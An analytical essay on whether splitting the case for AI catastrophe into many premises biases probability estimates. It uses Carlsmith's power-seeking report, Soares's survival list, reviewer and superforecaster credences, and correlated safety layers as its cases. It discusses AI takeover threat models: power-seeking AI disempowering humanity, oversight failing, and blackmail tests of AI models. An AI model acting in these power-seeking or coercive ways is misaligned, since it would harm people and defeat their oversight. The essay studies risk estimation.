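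It is also unclear whether the stages misled Silver. He said that he had acted like a pundit and attached numbers to his opinions instead of building a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Did data journalism lose*, blames motivated reasoning and says that the writers at Silver's site were slow to give up a conclusion they liked. On this account, they disliked Trump and put too much trust in a theory that party leaders choose the nominee, so Silver would probably have given Trump a very low chance even without listing any stages. He did eventually move beyond the stages. Morris (2016) reports that he still gave Trump only a 12 or 13% chance in early January, but that was already about twice the 6% implied by four remaining stages at 50% each.

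Forecasts that don't multiply the probabilities of separate stages can fail just as badly. Fortune (2016) noted in March that Bernie Sanders had just won the Michigan Democratic primary after a forecast gave him a 1% chance.

Some forecasters think that splitting a question into steps corrects a tendency to overestimate. One who commented on Carlsmith's draft said that people forecasting world events tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that asking what else would have to follow, such as how an armed clash would turn into a war, usually lowers the estimate. The longest chain this forecaster could remember using had four steps. A lower estimate after splitting is therefore not by itself evidence of bias, because the first estimate may have been too high.

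A proper test would need many staged forecasts, collected before the results were known. If events that forecasters put at 5% happened 15% of the time, that would show a downward bias. Comparing these forecasts with unstaged forecasts of the same events would show whether the stages had caused the bias. Following each forecast as its stages passed, as Yudkowsky did with Silver's, would also help. If forecasters give a later stage a 50% chance assuming the earlier ones succeed, it should succeed in about half the cases where the earlier ones did.

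Kaufman ended his reply by asking for more examples of the method working or failing. Seven years later, *Multiple stages of fallacy* accepted that the bias was real, but reported seeing several people claim that the method's record proved it and no good evidence that it did.

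## Does it help to ask what survival requires instead?

A long list of steps to an outcome tends to make that outcome look improbable. Carlsmith listed the steps to catastrophe, but some pessimists list the steps to survival instead, which makes survival look unlikely.

### Sixteen things that have to go right

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, did this in July 2022. People kept telling him that he seemed to expect humanity to thread a needle in order to reach catastrophe. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, replied that survival is the narrow target. He thought ruin more than 90% likely "in our lifetimes", and he listed sixteen things that need to go right, under three headings:

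- **The world.** There has to be some way of using early AGI to keep the world from being destroyed. A leading organisation has to know of it, accept it and have time to carry it out, and governments mustn't get in the way.
- **The technical work.** Researchers have to spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- **The organisation.** Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones, its staff have to notice warning signs, and nobody can leak the technology.

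Soares calls ruin disjunctive because, in his account, failure at any one of these points could cause it. He also calls the list a toy model. It omits some ways to survive, much as Carlsmith's list omits some ways to die. Some items can substitute for others, since a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team. People might also avoid the problem altogether, for example by copying human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI.

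This argument also has a hidden premise. A commenter called titotal objected that Soares assumes, without saying so, that a rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. Without that premise, a failure on the list leads to an AI with the wrong goals, but not necessarily to ruin. Bensinger answered that human intelligence is a low bar. In Go, he wrote, only a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. He called this a strong hint rather than a proof. It may be weaker evidence than that, because Go has fixed rules and doesn't involve the physical world.

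In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares had given a reason to think survival is the more demanding outcome. He argued that to end the danger, people must use an AI to stop every other AI from destroying the world, and must leave the future in good hands. An AI that doesn't care about people has a much wider choice of actions, because destruction needs less delicacy. This argument supports his view if safety depends on one decisive act, but it matters less if people can control AI through many smaller measures, none of which has to be perfect.

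### Same claims, different wording

Suppose a catastrophe happens if and only if A, B and C are all true. Then we escape it if at least one of them is false. These two descriptions are equivalent, so they give the same probabilities. If each claim has an 80% probability given that the earlier ones are true, the probability of catastrophe is 51%. The probability of escaping it is 20% (A is false), plus 16% (A is true but B is false), plus 13% (A and B are true but C is false), which makes 49%.

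The blogger whose 2.6% estimate Harms criticised had already worded his five stages as chances of avoiding catastrophe, such as a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns the AI. Restating that as a 30% chance that training fails to align it does not change his estimate.

But Soares's list makes a different claim about the world from Carlsmith's, not the same claim reworded. One false premise on Carlsmith's list is enough to prevent the catastrophe it describes, whereas Soares's list requires people to succeed at many things. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses the two men as its examples and notes that both kinds of model are simplifications. A disaster might happen if two conditions hold together, or if a third holds alone. Carlsmith and Soares could also both be partly right. For instance, Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones,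 might be false only if most of Soares's technical items go well.

A forecaster who is wary of high probabilities can reach very different estimates depending on which outcome they split into steps. Suppose the correct probability of catastrophe is 50%. Someone who splits catastrophe into six steps should give each one about 89%, and so should someone who splits survival into six steps, such as getting through each of the next six decades. If both write 80% because it sounds more modest, the first puts catastrophe at 26%, while the second puts survival at 26% and catastrophe at 74%.

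Asking how likely each step is to fail doesn't make people less timid in their estimates. Someone reluctant to give a step 95% will probably be just as reluctant to give its failure 5%.

### Lifland's complaint about the framing

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk much higher, thought its framing biased readers towards low estimates. He wanted people to ask how the world reaches safety, rather than how it reaches a catastrophe, as Carlsmith does. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which players aim for "win conditions", positions from which they are confident of winning. For AI, the final win condition is a world in which the chance that anyone builds a catastrophic system has fallen to almost zero.

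Lifland's main reason was that there will be many developers. A reader of Carlsmith's premises may imagine one AI system and ask whether it would disempower humanity. Lifland thought the reader should instead ask whether the world will reach a point where nobody deploys such a system.

Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If all 20 use the same methods and would make the same mistake, that chance stays at 5%. So the number of developers matters to the extent that they fail separately. Carlsmith's fourth premise does refer to "some" deployed systems, which covers all 20 developers, but a reader could easily miss that when assigning the premise a probability.

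Carlsmith replied that the question of how to reach a good future was too broad, because it would also cover people misusing well-behaved AI, futures that are merely mediocre, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that some of this was outside the project's scope. But he thought that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes should work out which states of the world would be stable enough to prevent them.

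He also suggested that people who use Carlsmith's framing should at least compare it with the other one, which is a useful check. Someone who accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe, but also thinks survival needs six things with a 90% chance each, has put survival at 53%. Since that leaves 42% unexplained, they must either think that catastrophes outside Carlsmith's premises are very likely or change some of their numbers. A 95% chance of survival would need an average of more than 99% for each of the six.

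### Four ways to survive

The two-premise argument that Cappelen and colleagues analyse is wrong if humanity survives, and they find four main ways that could happen. In the first two, AI never becomes extremely powerful:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.

In the other two, AI becomes extremely powerful but doesn't destroy humanity:

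- **Alignment:** the AI systems' goals don't lead them to destroy people.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

The paper treats these as four layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. The authors compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where the first head saves everyone and four tails in a row are fatal. Their examples, which use the chain rule, are:

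| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

(The middle columns give each layer's chance of success if the earlier ones fail.)

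The paper makes two slips with these figures. It says that a forecaster who gives each layer between 5% and 25% will put the chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%. It also says that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio of their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

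Each premise holds only if two layers fail, so the two premises now require four judgments. A moderate optimist gives each layer a 50% chance of success, which makes each premise 25% likely and destruction about 6% likely. Someone who saw only the two-premise version, and gave each premise 50%, would put destruction at 25%, four times as high. To agree with that person, the moderate optimist would have to lower each layer's chance of success to 29%.

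Although the paper is framed around survival, it calculates the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of four failures. This biases a timid forecaster's estimate downward, as Carlsmith's list does. Anyone who never gives a failure more than 90% gets at most 66%, the pessimist's figure. To reach Soares's figure of over 90%, a forecaster would need to give each failure more than 97% on average.

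The four stories shift the burden of explanation to sceptics. Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics to say how humanity will survive, instead of merely calling the route to destruction speculative. This can expose the sceptic's own hidden premises, although it doesn't change any probability. For example, a person who is confident that AI won't destroy humanity may never have decided whether they are relying on a ban or on oversight.

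The paper concludes that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, keeping destruction at or below 5% requires alignment and oversight to have at least a 75% chance of saving it in the remaining cases. The paper considers this a strong demand on optimists. But a 50% chance of alignment, and a 50% chance of oversight if alignment fails, already give 75%. The argument depends heavily on the claim that the plateaus have at most an 80% chance, and that claim relies on the paper's period of a few thousand years.

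The long period also makes the individual stories harder to believe. Oversight has to work for as long as powerful AI exists. If it has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A ban requires decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, to judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and to overcome the incentive for each country or company to carry on alone. So a story that sounds like one claim can contain a list like Soares's. A reader who judges it as a single claim may overestimate the chance of survival, just as a reader of a merged premise can overestimate the chance of catastrophe.

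### Two dozen successes

A dialogue on the forum LessWrong turns the charge of the multiple-stage fallacy against the pessimists. Its two invented speakers are Doomimir, who expects catastrophe, and Simplicia, who doubts it. They discuss the moment when AI becomes too strong for people to correct. Until then, developers can test a system and fix what goes wrong, but afterwards a mistake is fatal, so their methods have to work the first time.

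Doomimir asks Simplicia to suppose that two dozen things change at that moment. He says that even if developers foresee three-quarters of these changes and prepare solutions, some solutions will fail, and nobody will have prepared for the remaining changes.

Simplicia asks whether this is the fallacy that pessimists complain about in others. Suppose the true chance of success is 90%. If someone divides success into 24 parts and gives each a 95% chance, the product is only 29%. Getting back to 90% requires about 99.6% for each part, which sounds absurdly confident. She says the same method would also "prove" that nobody could build an AI that makes attractive pictures, because it would have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go together. Yet such systems exist. The skills are correlated, since a system that learns one in the right way has probably learned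 many of the others.

Doomimir calls this a stupid question and doesn't answer it. One reader answered that early picture generators were terrible, and that developers could improve them over many attempts because a bad picture harms nobody. This is a good reply to the example. It gives a reason to expect a lower chance of success at each step when there is only one attempt, but it doesn't show that the 24 steps are independent.

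Another forum post describes a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many ways an outcome could happen, slightly overestimates the probability of each and adds them up. Suppose ten routes to catastrophe exclude one another and each has a true probability of 2%, for a total of 20%. A forecaster who thinks it isn't sensible to go below 5% will give each route 5% and get 50%. If the routes can overlap, adding their probabilities is also a mistake, because it counts some futures more than once. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a total probability of about 40%, not 50%.

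The author says that people rarely do this sum explicitly. More often they just say that the case for something "is disjunctive" and leave the listener to imagine a high number. That may make the error harder to catch, because a written total above 100% would show that something is wrong, whereas a product of probabilities that are all too low is still a valid probability. The author doesn't claim that every disjunctive argument commits the fallacy. An argument does so only if it overestimates the individual routes, and a pessimist can defend each estimate with evidence.

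### Do the successes come together?

Simplicia's objection would be much weaker if the required successes were independent and each was clearly well below 99%. Soares raises the objection himself and agrees that the items on his list are correlated, mainly because the world is, in his word, "derpy". His example is the American government's early response to COVID, which included banning private testing. He accepts that humanity's chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances, and says that adding more items can't reduce it below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

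Soares's argument therefore depends much less on the length of his list than it appears to. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will be competent, which gives each of the sixteen items a 95% chance, and a 90% chance that it will be incompetent, which gives each a 30% chance. If the items are independent within each case, survival has a probability of about 4.4%, nearly all of it from the competent case. Cutting the list to eight items raises this to only 6.6%, but doubling the chance of competence raises it to 8.8%. The long argument is close to a short one whose main premise is that humanity won't become much more competent about AGI than it is about other things, and one bad response to a pandemic is limited evidence for that premise.

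Correlation between safety measures can raise or lower the chance of survival, depending on how many of them must work. For example, three measures might each have a 70% chance of working.

| How the measures behave | Survival if all three must work | Survival if any one is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 34% | 97% |
| All work or all fail together | 70% | 70% |

When safety measures tend to succeed or fail together, survival is more likely if it requires all of them to work, but less likely if any one of them would be enough. A pessimist who argues that safety measures fail together should accept that they also tend to succeed together. This is consistent with pessimism about Cappelen and colleagues' layers, but it weakens an argument for catastrophe based on a long list of required successes.

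Engineers have found that supposedly separate safeguards often fail together. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains that an unlikely shared cause can matter more than all the independent failures. For example, if two barriers each fail 1% of the time for separate reasons, they fail together once in 10,000 cases. An additional 0.1% chance of something that defeats both, such as a loss of power, makes a joint failure about eleven times as likely.

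People's mistakes can also be a shared cause of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who tested programs that different people had written independently for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their faults had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a task. Other researchers later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found many shared failures.

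Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about AI safety. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, they would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. They judged that the techniques developers can most easily add today, such as training on human ratings, share almost all of their weaknesses. All but one of the techniques could fail if an AI behaves well in training and then applies what it learned in a dangerous way elsewhere.

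But some of the techniques complement each other. In a debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering changes how a model internally represents ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai think that combining the two would avoid almost all the weaknesses they list, if the techniques are compatible. They call their analysis highly exploratory, and it is based on their own judgments rather than measured failure rates.

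This evidence concerns safeguards, some of them in software, so it doesn't directly measure whether governments tend to handle AI sensibly in the same cases where laboratories solve alignment. But it doesn't support pessimists in treating the required successes as independent, and Soares's own appeal to general incompetence suggests they are correlated.

A better argument is that achieving one thing survival requires can make another harder to achieve. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of access to powerful AI. Restricting it to governments and trusted companies might prevent some disasters, but it makes it easier for a small group to seize too much power. Widening access has the opposite effects. If survival needs protection from both dangers, and each protection has a 60% chance, the chance of getting both is 36% if they are independent but could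 be as low as 20% if they conflict.

Cappelen and colleagues describe a similar conflict that unfolds over time. In their story, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. An accident in 2030 might have led to a ban that saved everyone. They don't conclude that people should allow accidents, because preventing one avoids its harm and may barely change the chance of a ban.

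Developers' records could provide more direct evidence. One reader of the LessWrong dialogue suggested looking at whether a team finds problems before they occur. A team that fixed problems A, B and C only after each had happened is less likely to prevent problem D than a team that prevented all three. A pessimist could use a record of late fixes to argue for a low chance of success without assuming that any of the steps are independent.

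## What happened when one case was stated at several lengths?

Carlsmith's argument is a useful test case because he and several other people put probabilities on it at more than one length. Carlsmith gave these conditional credences in 2021:

| Premise | Credence | His main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | None spelled out; the figure is his forecast of AI progress |
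| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | Many tasks may not need planning combined with strategic awareness |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | Training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may come first and prompt a response |
| 5. It disempowers humanity | 40% | $1 trillion is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
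| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He hadn't thought about this one much |

They multiply to 5.1%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

### From six premises to three

The shorter version in his appendix drops the premise about incentives and merges the last three into one. He assigned probabilities of 65% to APS systems being possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to deployed unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. Their product is 4.6%, which he also reported as about 5%.

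The agreement is weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because he already knew the first answer when he wrote the second version. He says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent. He also doubts that the short version did much to remove bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. A better test would give each version to people who hadn't seen the other.

The short version's total is also slightly lower than the long version's, which is inconsistent, because anyone who accepts all six premises has to accept the three. The likely cause is rounding, since Carlsmith's credences go up in steps of five percentage points. If he had given the short version's last premise 25% instead of 20%, its total would have been 5.7%.

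He did avoid the merging mistake. He lowered premise 3 from 40% to 35% in the short version because it no longer assumes strong incentives, and he thought that without them an unsafe system would be less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. His numbers imply that he gave premise 3 about 15% in cases without strong incentives. Strong incentives (80%) followed by premise 3 (40%) gives 32%, so the other 3 percentage points have to come from the 20% of cases without them.

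Carlsmith also wrote three-step and six-step versions about avoiding catastrophe, in case readers think it more virtuous to put low probabilities on whatever claim they see. He subtracted each original credence from 100%, so both versions give about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He thought it might be valuable to expand the argument into many more premises to expose any conjunctiveness still hidden in it, but he didn't attempt this, so he compared his six premises only with a shorter list.

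His estimate was much less stable than the match between 5.1% and 4.6% suggests. Low values for all six premises gave him a total of about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. By May 2022 it was above 10%. In the note announcing the change, he didn't say which premises he had revised, but he had told Soares that he was thinking of raising premise 5, because a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment seemed more closely linked than he had allowed. Doubling that credence to 80% would bring the total to 10.3%, a far larger change than the one from halving the number of premises.

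### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own credences. Twelve reviews are public, by reviewers including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. The "Product" column below shows the product of each reviewer's credences, and the last column shows the overall probability listed for that reviewer.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated |
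| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | None | >80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.0005% | <0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
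| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None | 1.7% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
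| Nate Soares | 85% | Not used | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | | | 77% | >77% |

(The products treat a missing credence as 100%.)

The stated figure equals or nearly equals the product in every row except Kokotajlo's. Most of the stated figures are probably just the products, since someone who estimated the total separately would rarely arrive at the same 0.4% or 3.5%. The match therefore doesn't show that multiplying leaves people's judgement undistorted.

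Garfinkel confirmed this for his own row in a comment under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He wrote that his credences implied 0.4%, which surprised him. He would have predicted something "closer to a couple percent", about five times as much. He thought the number of premises might have pushed his answer down, even if the argument needs them all. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to this too. The table shows no gap for Garfinkel because it contains only one of his two answers.

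Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, is the only reviewer who let his overall estimate differ from the product of his premises. The product is 44%, but he stated 65%. He wrote that his real view was more pessimistic than the product for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy, and he also argued for deferring at least a little to people who expect catastrophe.

The reviewers disagreed about length as well. The anonymous software engineer wanted a simpler, less detailed argument, while Nanda wanted an extra variable for warning shots, smaller accidents that might alert people before a large one. One commenter merged the last three premises in his own estimate because splitting them hadn't helped his intuitions.

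Splitting the case into six premises made it easy to see where people disagreed. Kokotajlo's total is about 108 times Garfinkel's. Premise 3 accounts for a factor of 5 (75% against 15%), premise 5 for a factor of about 3, and premise 1 for about 2.6. The other three premises together account for less than 3. Thorstad's total is so low almost entirely because of premises 3 and 5. With Carlsmith's 40% for each, it would be 0.7%, about 32,000 times as high.

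One commenter laughed at Thorstad's figure. Another replied that very low credences are fine in principle, though he also thought some of the numbers in the table were ridiculous. Thorstad's main complaint in 2021, which he was still making in 2026, was that Carlsmith needed a stronger positive case for expecting AI systems to seek power. But a credence as low as 0.1% in a claim requires some reason to think it false, not just weak arguments for it.

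The reviewers could see Carlsmith's numbers, which may have influenced theirs. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, chose his credences without looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that they came to 3%, or about 4% once he decided that he had set premise 4 too low. Shah therefore reached an answer close to Carlsmith's independently, but he used the same six premises, so his result doesn't show how a different number of premises would have affected the estimate.

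### Soares at three premises and at six

Soares is the only reviewer in the table who used the three-premise version, and he gave his reasons in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*:

1. **AI this capable is possible by 2070: 85%.** Fifteen years earlier, people had argued that AGI was far away because AI couldn't recognise images, play Go or write simple programs. Nearly all of those obstacles had since fallen, and nobody could name equally clear ones to replace them.
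2. **Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people will deploy: 95%.** Alignment needn't be extraordinarily hard. It only has to take longer than the gap between the first team building AGI and somebody deploying one. Soares also expected people to deploy systems that look bad. If one drafted plans to kill everybody, its developers might retrain it until the plans stopped appearing.
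3. **Deployed unsafe systems cause an existential catastrophe: 95%.** Few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so a warning on that scale probably won't come. If it did, people would waste it. COVID was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he bet that it wouldn't end research that makes viruses more dangerous.

The product is 77%, and most of the remaining 23% is the chance that AGI takes longer than he expects. He thought 77% was too low, partly because some catastrophes fall outside the three premises.

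Carlsmith disputed the second and third. He expected developers to spend years working with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to learn from them. On warnings, he pointed to the strong public reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could readily imagine research bans and intense international coordination. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds, but thought it would require too narrow a range of circumstances to be likely.

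Carlsmith and Soares put numbers on the same three premises, so length can't explain why Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Definitions may explain a little of the difference, because Soares replaced Carlsmith's APS systems with his own idea of an AI worth worrying about, though he thought the two were roughly the same.

Soares then tried the six-premise version, predicting that it would give him a lower number. Working quickly and to the nearest 5%, he chose credences of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop from 77% as a sign that he hadn't fully avoided the multiple-stage fallacy himself.

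Only about half of the drop comes from splitting his last premise, which had 95% in the short version, into three steps at 95%, 95% and 100%. Two equally likely steps would need about 97.5% each to multiply to 95%, but someone who rounds to the nearest 5% has to choose between 95% and 100%. Rounding could easily have raised his answer instead. The rest of the drop comes from premise 3, which he gave 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one, although it makes the same claim in both because he gave incentives 100%. If he had kept it at 95%, the long version would have come to 73%.

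More generally, Soares suspected that the structure of Carlsmith's argument had produced the 5% estimate. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain will tend to give each step a probability near 50%, which gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is very close to the geometric mean of those two figures.

The reviewers' table gives this suspicion some support, since the median stated total among the eleven who used the six-premise form was 2%. But they didn't get there by assigning about 50% to every premise, since only 11 of their 64 credences lie between 40% and 60%. Their totals also run from almost zero to 65%, so using six premises plainly didn't push everyone towards the 1.6% that 50% on each would give.

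Soares, like Lifland, wanted people to also consider what survival requires, and he didn't think shortening the list was the right fix. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that approaches alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival 22.5% likely. He said these weren't his own numbers. Carlsmith answered that the result depends mostly on whether survival requires all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance.

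Carlsmith also defended having at least three premises, because he thought a good formulation should reflect how conjunctive an argument really is. "You will win the lottery, and then lightning will strike you while a shark eats you" requires several unlikely events, however briefly it is stated. He thought AI arriving, alignment being difficult, and people failing and dying were separate in the same way, because reasonable people can be unsure of each for different reasons.

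He also sketched an even shorter version with two premises: AGI arrives by 2070, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right that doom is very likely if it does. The second premise contains nearly everything in dispute. Readers can judge it only by deciding how far to trust them or by examining the longer argument they would give.

### The superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting events. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have a group of them review his report and answer the same questions. They first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could add their views. After a last round of updates in May 2023, it took the median of everyone's final answers. Carlsmith published the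 results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Difficulty of safe systems | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
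| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three. They put the combined probability of the first four premises, which end in a trillion dollars of damage, at 10%, close to his 14%. They disagreed with him about what would happen after that. Carlsmith gave little weight to their answer on premise 6, because whether disempowerment would be so bad is partly an ethical question. In the three-premise version, all these differences would have appeared as a single disagreement about the last premise.

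Their stated 1% is about five times the product of their medians. Medians can produce such a gap even when nobody is biased, so the gap isn't necessarily a measure of the bias caused by multiplying. Suppose three forecasters judge an argument with two premises. The first gives them 90% and 20%, the second 20% and 90%, and the third 20% and 20%. All three multiply correctly and get 18%, 18% and 4%. The median of their totals is 18%, but the median for each premise is 20%, and the product of those medians is only 4%. The median total is more than four times as high because different forecasters doubted different premises.

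Testing whether multiplying lowered anyone's estimate requires comparing the product of each person's answers with the overall estimate that person stated. For at least one of the AI experts among the superforecasters, the two were almost the same. That person gave 80%, 90%, 37.5%, 37.5%, 0.1% and 0.1%, which multiply to 0.00001%, and stated 0.000009%. But as with the earlier reviewers, such a close match suggests that the person derived the stated estimate from the product.

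The survey described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked forecasters whether the product of their credences differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The earlier reviewers' survey had no such question. Carlsmith's summary quotes the forecasters' question but doesn't tally the answers, so the overall results don't show how many forecasters noticed a gap or which way it went.

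In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. They gave only a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, which is a fairer comparison with their 1%. The 6% question also allows 130 more years for the catastrophe to happen and covers any loss of control, whether or not Carlsmith's six premises hold. These differences could easily account for the remaining factor of 2.4, even if splitting the question had no effect.

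An APS system needs to beat the best humans only at some set of powerful tasks, so the 40% for AGI and the 80% for APS systems are compatible. Carlsmith granted this, but left open whether the difference in definition justifies so large a gap.

### Length against disagreement

Four people gave answers at more than one length, counting a direct estimate as the shortest version of all.

| Person | Six premises | Three premises | Direct estimate |
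| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 4.6% | Not given separately |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | Not given | A couple of percent |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | Not given | 65% |
| Soares | 69% | 77% | Above 77% |

For three of the four people, the shorter version gives the higher probability, as Yudkowsky would expect. But Soares and Kokotajlo already believed in the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares had predicted the direction of his own result. Garfinkel mentioned his other estimate only because the product had surprised him, and reviewers who weren't surprised had less reason to comment. A direct estimate may also include catastrophes that the six premises leave out, as Soares's did. Results from four people chosen this way can't settle whether there is a general bias.

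These comparisons give some idea of the size of the difference. The largest gap between one reviewer's own estimates is Garfinkel's, a factor of about five, and Kokotajlo's is 1.5. Reviewers differ from each other far more. Even without the two lowest and two highest of the twelve stated totals, the rest range from 0.4% to 30%, a factor of 75. Even if Garfinkel's estimate of a couple of percent better reflects what he believes, he is still much closer to Aschenbrenner than to Kokotajlo.

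A factor of five could still change a reader's mind about whether a risk deserves serious attention, especially when the product is below 1%. But correcting for length wouldn't bring the reviewers close to agreement.

### The first two premises in 2026

Some of Carlsmith's premises may come true long before 2070, which would provide another check. If premises 1 and 2 are both true, his 2021 credences for the other four multiply to 9.9%, nearly twice his original estimate.

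Premise 2 is well supported, as the AI companies' stated aims in Linch's essay suggest. In the dispute over whether Carlsmith's 80% had been too low, one participant offered to bet that strong incentives already existed, and suggested testing this by whether spending towards APS systems exceeded $1 billion a year. His opponent agreed that people would very probably pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system immediately, but still gave the premise only 90% to 95% because other kinds of AI might compete with APS systems. He also noted that the report barely defines a "strong" incentive, which makes the premise hard to settle by looking at spending.

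Premise 1 is harder to score because it combines planning, strategic awareness and advanced capability. The blackmail tests that Linch cites are some evidence of the first two, although experimenters set up the situations. Advanced capability is harder to judge because people can disagree about which tasks confer enough power to count. The doubts that Thorstad cites concern AI capable of disempowering humanity, but premise 1 requires less, since a system could outperform the best scientists or strategists without being able to disempower humanity.

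Granting both premises changes the reviewers' positions by very different amounts:

- Wallace rises from 2% to 21%, because his low total came mostly from giving premise 1 only 10%.
- Aschenbrenner rises from 0.5% to 2.6%, and Garfinkel from 0.4% to 1.7%.
- Lifland rises from 30% to 51%.
- The superforecasters' medians give only 0.3%, up from 0.2%, since they already expected both premises to be true.

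News about AI progress should therefore change Wallace's view a lot, but changing the superforecasters' view that much would take news about whether people can contain a dangerous system.

The three-premise version makes this kind of update harder. Granting its first premise raises Carlsmith's short total from 4.6% to 7%. A reader who then learns that the incentives are strong has no premise about incentives to update. The new information should raise the 35% for premise 3 back to 40% and the 20% for the last premise to about 25%, which gives 9.9% again, but only someone who knows what Carlsmith left out would think to make both changes.

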